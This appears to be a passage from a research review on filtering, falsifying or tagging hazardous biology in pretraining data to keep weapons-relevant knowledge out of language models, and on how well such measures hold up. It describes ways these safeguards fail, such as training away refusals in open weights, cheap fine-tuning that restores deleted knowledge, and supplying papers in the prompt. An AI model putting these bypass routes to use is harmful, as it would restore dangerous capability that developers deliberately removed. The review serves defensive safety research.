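*Deep Ignorance* tested this with 24,453 documents on biology relevant to biological threats, which Claude 3.7 Sonnet falsified in two ways. A mild version swapped numbers, technical terms and the names of organisms, genes and chemicals, so that a non-expert would notice nothing. One example in the paper describes the anthrax bacterium as cone-shaped. A drastic version kept each passage's subject but replaced its content with school vocabulary about the parts of a cell, and the results were close to nonsense. These documents were mixed into the last part of pretraining for models whose data had already been filtered.

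The false documents didn't work. They seemed to slow down attackers who later trained the models on real biology, but only slightly and only on multiple-choice questions. On other measures, they were more likely to raise the models' scores than to lower them.

False text can't teach true biology, so the researchers looked for other explanations. The documents may have made the models familiar enough with biological language to guess better. Guessing can work on WMDP-Bio, where always choosing the longest answer scores 46% and choosing at random would score 25%. The researchers used versions of the test that remove many, but perhaps not all, of these shortcuts.

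They also suspect that the falsehoods were too inconsistent for a model to believe. Claude rewrote each document separately, so two documents might give the same bacterium different false shapes. Slocum and colleagues made models believe that cakes bake at 450°F by using 40,000 documents that all agreed. Doing the same for a whole field would require inventing a consistent false biology, and a model that believed it would be useless to doctors.

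Wrong answers can also be dangerous, because an answer can name the wrong virus and still describe a usable technique. Lee, Han and Yun asked models open-ended questions from WMDP-Bio after applying methods meant to make them forget the subject. One of these models answered 91% of the questions incorrectly, yet at least one of three judge models flagged actionable details in 14% of its responses.

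### Keeping the knowledge on purpose

Lee, Han and Yun argue that developers should control when a model uses weapons-relevant knowledge instead of trying to remove it. Their method, Token Inoculation, is a form of marking in which a special token precedes each hazardous sentence during further pretraining. In post-training, the model learns to answer hazardous questions when the token is present and to refuse them when it is absent, and the developer never supplies the token after training.

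On Qwen2.5-14B, this method lowered the WMDP-Bio score from 79.2% to 17.9%, which is below chance because the model refused most of the questions. Its average score on three groups of general and biology questions fell only from 79.7% to 74.2%. A model trained on the refusals without the hazardous answers scored 1.9% on WMDP-Bio but only 47.9% on the general and biology questions, because it also refused many harmless biology questions. When the researchers varied how many of the hazardous answers in training were correct, the models that knew more about the subject tended to refuse more selectively.

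This is a serious argument for leaving technical knowledge in a model, and it would also apply to rewritten text. But it assumes that the company keeps the weights private. Although typing the token into a question didn't help an outsider, someone with the weights could train away the refusals and get answers the model had already learned. Lee, Han and Yun exclude that case from their claims.

### The missing measurement

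Nobody appears to have published a WMDP-Bio score for a model trained on rewritten harmful text. Maini and colleagues tested general knowledge, common sense and mathematics, as did Sam and colleagues when they reused the SafeLM data. *Deep Ignorance* tested two of Maini and colleagues' models for general ability and for resistance to attempts to make them comply with harmful requests, but reported no WMDP-Bio scores for them. The claim that rewriting leaves weapons-relevant knowledge in place therefore rests on reasoning about how the recipe works, on experiments with harmless facts and on MedSafetyWorld.

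Testing SafeLM itself would probably not settle the question. Maini and colleagues' models scored barely above chance on MMLU, whatever their pretraining data, so a low score on WMDP-Bio would be weak evidence about the effect of rewriting. The models in *Deep Ignorance* would be more suitable. They have 6.9 billion parameters, and the one trained on unfiltered data answered about half of the WMDP-Bio questions correctly. One could train three more models on the same data, with the technical biology documents kept, deleted, or rewritten by a model given SafeLM's instructions. A fourth, trained on rewrites that leave out quantities and conditions, would show how much of any effect of rewriting comes from omitting those details.

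The multiple-choice score might not distinguish the last two very well. Many WMDP-Bio questions ask about concepts, and a rewrite can explain a concept while omitting every quantity. A model trained on such rewrites could score highly but be unable to give a working protocol. Evaluators could also ask the questions in open-ended form and count the actionable details in the answers, as in the soap recipe.

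### From text to the laboratory

Even a complete written procedure may not be enough. The soap recipe says to stir until the mixture thickens, but a beginner doesn't know how thick it should be or what to do if it separates. Laboratory biology requires many such judgements. WMDP-Bio doesn't test them, and general-purpose models score highly on it. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (May 2026) gives scores between 78% and 86% for four open-weight models, two of which were built mainly for programming.

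*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks. This is better evidence about real ability than any written exam. But a trial of this size can miss a moderate effect, so the help may still have been useful. For example, if 10% of unaided novices succeeded, a trial with two groups of about 75 would probably miss a rise to 20% among those with AI help.

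Developers were already taking precautions around that time. *Deep Ignorance* quotes Anthropic's 2025 statement that it "could not rule out" that Claude Opus 4 could significantly help people with basic scientific training make or obtain such weapons. OpenAI likewise treated its ChatGPT Agent as highly capable in biology and chemistry.

Models have improved a great deal since the trial. In its *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026), Anthropic treated that model as having reached the lower of its two risk thresholds, for known chemical and biological weapons. In November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one, for novel weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed but doubted that such tests would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened. A company that runs its own models can respond to such a jump by tightening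 its safeguards, but a developer can't recall published weights, and whatever technical detail the rewritten pages preserved will still be in those weights when people have better tools for using it.

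## Why does deletion remove technical knowledge more reliably than toxic behaviour?

A developer who does not want to preserve a dangerous procedure can delete the page instead of rewriting it. Deletion has had mixed results with toxic text but has worked much better on technical biology. The best evidence comes from *Deep Ignorance*, whose models still performed worse in that subject than an ordinary model, even after long further training on it.

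### Filtering biology out of a training set

The researchers started from the same biology papers they used for their false rewrites. A language model extracted about 6,000 terms typical of these papers, and a program searched every training document for them. More than 90% of documents contained fewer than two of the terms and stayed in the training data. A small classifier then checked whether the rest were really about the subject. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training, because the classifier processed only the flagged documents.

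For the first 500 billion tokens, the researchers left out the classifier and deleted every document the word list flagged, 8.4% of the total. For the last 50 billion, they tried filtering both with and without the classifier. The word list alone deleted 9.4% of documents, and adding the classifier reduced that to 5.0%, so the classifier cleared almost half of the flagged documents.

All the models had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on the same number of tokens. The ordinary model answered about half of the WMDP-Bio questions correctly. The filtered models scored close to chance, and no better than chance when they assessed each answer without the alternatives. Filtering hardly changed scores on general knowledge and common sense, although the stricter filter slightly lowered the general knowledge scores.

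### Further training and open-book questions

The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models what they had missed by training them on the threat-related papers for 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens. The filtered models improved but still scored noticeably below the ordinary model, even though the test questions draw on papers of this kind. When the researchers instead protected an ordinary model with circuit breaking, it regained its knowledge after a small part of this training.

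Further training on Wikipedia articles was enough to undo circuit breaking but did not change the filtered models' scores. Circuit breaking had apparently hidden knowledge that the filtered models had never learned.

Filtering failed when the prompt supplied the information. The researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions from summaries of biology papers. Without the summaries, the filtered models did little better than chance. With the right summary in the prompt, they did almost as well as the unfiltered model. Circuit breaking prevented models from using the summaries, but no combination of defences held up when models were trained further and then given the questions with the summaries.

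This matters because many models can now search the web. The researchers reply that a person who can find the right paper needs the model less, but finding it may be the hard part. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, note that human experts search their own field better than novices do, and that nobody seems to have tested whether the same is true of large models. If it is, a model without the technical knowledge would still be at a disadvantage when using a search engine.

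### A smaller effect at Anthropic

A similar experiment at Anthropic had a smaller effect. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) used a classifier to delete text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the subject fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since guessing gives 25%, filtering cut the model's lead over guessing by a third, from 8.7 points to 5.8. In *Deep Ignorance*, filtering removed nearly all of the lead.

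*Deep Ignorance* favoured deleting too much over deleting too little, while Chen and colleagues chose a threshold at which they found no significant loss of performance on harmless tests. Chen and colleagues' ordinary model also knew little about the subject already, so there was less knowledge to remove and a clear result was harder to get.

The researchers also had trouble choosing a classifier. A prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best on a test set of model-written documents. But when they used it to recheck the documents that a smaller classifier had flagged, the model trained on the filtered data answered slightly more of the weapons questions correctly than a model trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that the test documents were too unlike real web pages. A developer therefore can't rely on a filter's accuracy score and has to train a model to find out whether the filter works.

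### A hypothesis about facts and inclinations

*Deep Ignorance* offers an explicitly speculative explanation for why deletion works more reliably for biology than for toxicity. The researchers suspect that if a model needs some exposure to bad text to behave well, this applies only to propensities, such as toxicity or a willingness to comply with harmful requests, because a model can show these without knowing anything precise. Scientific knowledge is precise and comes from a small share of the training documents, so a model that never trains on those documents has no other way to learn it.

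A model that has learned how recipes work but nothing about soap is unlikely to guess the soap recipe. If it picks the weight of lye, the temperature and the drying time from ten plausible values each, it will get all three right one time in 1,000. An insult is much easier to guess, because hundreds of words would complete "They are nothing but" offensively, and the model can learn from harmless text which things people despise.

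The number of documents also matters, because every filter misses some. Suppose a filter catches 98% of its targets. If a laboratory finding appears in 20 documents, the filter has a two-in-three chance of deleting every copy. But a training set with 60 billion toxic tokens, the earlier estimate for a very large one, would still contain 1.2 billion of them after filtering.

### Testing the hypothesis

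If the hypothesis is right, harmless further training should bring back bad behaviour but not missing facts. Two separate experiments fit this prediction. The SafeLM model trained on only the safest pages refused almost every harmful request, but it refused fewer after further training on school mathematics. The mathematics can't have taught it to comply, so it must have weakened the refusals. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* had no hidden knowledge of threat-related biology for further training to uncover, and Wikipedia articles taught them none. The experiments used different models and tests, so the comparison is only suggestive.

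Rathi and Radford provide further evidence that knowledge and toxicity behave differently. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to remove it while keeping biology. For some models they deleted whole documents from the training data, and for others they replaced only the medical tokens with a placeholder. They then trained the models to refuse medical questions and answer others.

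The model with deleted tokens refused about twice as many medical questions as the ordinary model, and it refused hardly any other questions. Rathi and Radford think it only had to recognise unfamiliar words, which toxic text rarely contains. In line with this, the filtered models were poor at telling neurology from infectious disease, both of which were unfamiliar to them. But the deletion method mattered, because the model trained without whole medical documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

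A rival explanation is that biology is easier to filter. Technical papers use distinctive terms, so a word list finds most of them, while HarmFormer caught only 44% of pages with toxic hate and violence. When Rathi and Radford deliberately mislabelled some of their tokens, even a small increase in errors made deletion much less effective. Part of the difference between biology and toxicity could therefore come from the filters rather than from how models learn. To test this, researchers would have to delete both kinds of text from the same training set with equally accurate filters, and no published study appears to have done so.

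Deletion can also change how a model tends to behave. In *Alignment Pretraining*, deleting text about AI made a model choose misaligned actions less often. Perhaps this worked because what a model learns about how AI behaves comes from a fairly small and recognisable body of text, as its scientific knowledge does. However, the researchers concluded that if a model was also trained on documents about well-behaved AI, deletion added too little to justify the effort or the risk of losing useful text.

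The hypothesis is plausible but probably too simple. Deletion's success seems to depend on how much harmful text there is, how easily a filter finds it, and whether the model can work out the same thing from other text. These factors usually help deletion remove technical facts but make it less effective against toxicity.

### Larger models

So far, deletion has become more effective as models grow, even though larger models learn more from the same text and so might make better use of whatever a filter missed. Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. When tokens were deleted from the training data, the largest model predicted medical text only about as well as an ordinary model trained with one 7,000th of the computing power. When whole documents were deleted, the figure was about one 30th. Both gaps widened with model size.

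Deleting tokens probably works better than filtering whole documents because medical passages turn up in documents about other things. A document filter has to either keep the whole page, including the medical passages, or remove all of it. Even short passages can teach a model a surprising amount. Rathi and Radford recall that OpenAI's GPT-2 learned some basic French from short passages quoted in English pages.

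The same trend appears in models that work with proteins instead of words. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which researchers write as a string of letters, and a protein model learns to predict hidden letters in the string. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) deleted viral proteins from the training data of models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. The filtered models became worse at predicting viral proteins and the effects of mutations in them, but stayed about as good on other proteins. The loss was greater in larger models.

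Although the gap between filtered and ordinary models widens with size, a large enough filtered model could still overtake a small ordinary one. As the protein models grew, the filtered ones also became better at predicting viral mutations, but they gained only 36% as much as the ordinary ones. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse if very large models learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses. The largest model in any of these three studies has 6.9 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial models.

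### How long the ignorance lasts

When a model's weights are public, what matters most is how hard it is to restore the deleted knowledge. Deletion makes this harder than methods applied after training do, but it is still fairly easy. Maiwald and colleagues restored almost all of the lost ability in their largest protein model for less than $80 of computing time. They estimate that one of the long training runs in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100.

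*Deep Ignorance* concedes that someone who can run 100 steps of training can probably run thousands, but it expects good training data to be scarce, since the papers and test questions it used on weapons-related subjects cost over $200,000 to produce. An attacker who wanted real weapons knowledge would need material that is harder to find and judge. This argument is weaker for protein models, because most viral sequences are in public databases.

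A model that lacks technical knowledge at release also won't necessarily be slow to learn it later. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) dispute that missing information alone explains why the *Deep Ignorance* models resisted further training.

One response is to train the model against the unwanted subject as well as deleting documents about it. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) deleted the documents with the most medical content from a training set, up to 20% of its tokens. Every 50 training steps, they used some of the deleted documents for a step that raised the model's loss on medical text. They then measured how much medical text each model had to train on before it could predict such text as well as an ordinary model. The table gives these amounts in millions of tokens.

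| Parameters | Documents deleted | Medical tokens deleted | Documents deleted, with active suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 2.09 |

In the largest model, active suppression multiplied the amount of text needed by about 20, and its advantage grew with model size. But 2.09 million tokens is only 0.01% of the model's original training data. Glarou and Jaggi trained each model once, so the exact ratios are uncertain.

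With deletion alone, the largest model caught up after 100,000 tokens, about the length of a novel. In *Deep Ignorance*, 300 million tokens were not enough, probably because the tests were different. A model can become much better at predicting medical text by learning its vocabulary and style, which takes little text, but it needs the facts to answer exam questions. How well deletion holds up against further training therefore depends heavily on how recovery is measured.

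### Narrow topics and overlapping skills

Casper and colleagues review the research so far and conclude that deletion protects durably when it covers a whole field of science or engineering, but not when it targets a propensity or a niche topic. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise finds deletion more effective for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviours. The review has the same two lead authors as *Deep Ignorance*, so its conclusion is not an independent check on that paper's hypothesis.

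The result for niche topics doesn't fit that hypothesis well. If knowledge is easy to delete because it comes from few documents, niche topics should be the easiest to delete, but they aren't, probably because the rest of the field stays in the training data. A model that knows virology in general may be able to infer much about one virus, just as the models in the invented medical world worked backwards from permitted sentences. It may also be able to learn about the virus quickly from a few papers.

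In protein models, by contrast, a narrow deletion can work. Maiwald and colleagues compared two deletions from the training data of a model with 650 million parameters. One removed every viral protein and its close relatives, 4.8% of the data. The other removed only the proteins of viruses that infect humans, 0.11% of the data, yet it caused nearly two thirds as much loss of ability on viral proteins. That loss was mostly limited to the deleted virus families. Learning about one family apparently teaches these models little about another, whereas a language model learns from textbooks and review articles that connect the topics.

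Casper and colleagues leave open whether deletion can work where harmful and useful skills overlap, and give cybersecurity as the main example. People can use a report on a software flaw to fix the flaw or to exploit it. A model also needs to recognise the flaw when a programmer asks it to check some code. Deleting such reports would make the model worse at helping with both repairs and attacks, and deleting only the reports that attackers wrote would leave most of the technical content in the others.

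### What legitimate users lose

Deleting knowledge of a field also takes it away from the people who need it, and standard tests can miss the loss. *Deep Ignorance* reports little damage to biology, but its biology score is based on high-school and college questions. The researchers left out virology and medical genetics, where a vaccine researcher would first notice the loss, because those subjects overlap too much with what they were trying to remove.

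Chen and colleagues found that setting their filter too aggressively hurt chemistry and biology most. In *DETER*, all three treatments made the largest model worse at biology questions, although medicine was the only target. Deleting medical tokens did the most damage, followed by active suppression and then deleting documents.

A model that lacks knowledge of a subject may also give bad answers instead of declining to answer. One of Rathi and Radford's filtered models answered a user with "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria", and others gave fluent but false medical advice. A developer who deletes a subject therefore has to train the model to decline questions about it, or an honest user may be worse off than with no model.

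Companies that keep their weights private can restore some of the deleted knowledge for selected users. *Deep Ignorance* suggests that they could let trusted users' models search a database of sensitive papers. This would rely on the same ability to use supplied documents that weakens deletion as a safeguard. Rathi and Radford suggest training a second version on the deleted text for approved users, which would cost much less than starting again. Either way, somebody has to decide who qualifies, and a student or a scientist without a well-known employer may struggle to get access.

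*The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) warns that the methods that remove weapons text can also suppress any other information that a developer or government dislikes. Few people have the money and expertise to retrain a large model this way, but someone who quietly filters a public dataset can influence every model that other developers train on it. Users can't easily detect this, because a model that has never encountered a subject gives no sign that anyone removed it from the training data.

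### What developers say they delete

Developers publish little about their filters. EleutherAI, which led the research for *Deep Ignorance*, wrote in its 2025 summary of the paper that some companies report filtering for safety, including OpenAI for its open-weight gpt-oss models. It said that none of them describes its methods, how much it deletes or what effect this has, and it blamed competition and the risk of copyright lawsuits. Casper and colleagues made a similar complaint in 2026. They also cited a study that found filtering ineffective when applied to gpt-oss, so a company's statement that it filters its data is weak evidence that its model lacks the knowledge it tried to remove.

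The *Beam Model Technical Report*, from November 2026, shows how general such statements can be. The model's developers removed sexual material and personal data, and deleted duplicate documents so that the model would memorise less. They say future filtering will include detection tailored to individual harms. The report gives no figures for how much the existing filters removed and doesn't mention a filter for weapons-related science.

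Makers of biological models are more specific, perhaps because the categories are clearer. According to Maiwald and colleagues, the training data for Evo 2, a genome model, excludes viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants. The public version of ESM3, a protein model, was trained without a large set of viral proteins.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) proposes that developers share filters for child sexual abuse material, bioweapon protocols and similar content, because none of them benefits from training on it. Competitors could probably agree to share such filters. But a filter for bioweapon protocols would leave in most of the ordinary virology papers that *Deep Ignorance* had to delete, and many developers benefit from those papers.
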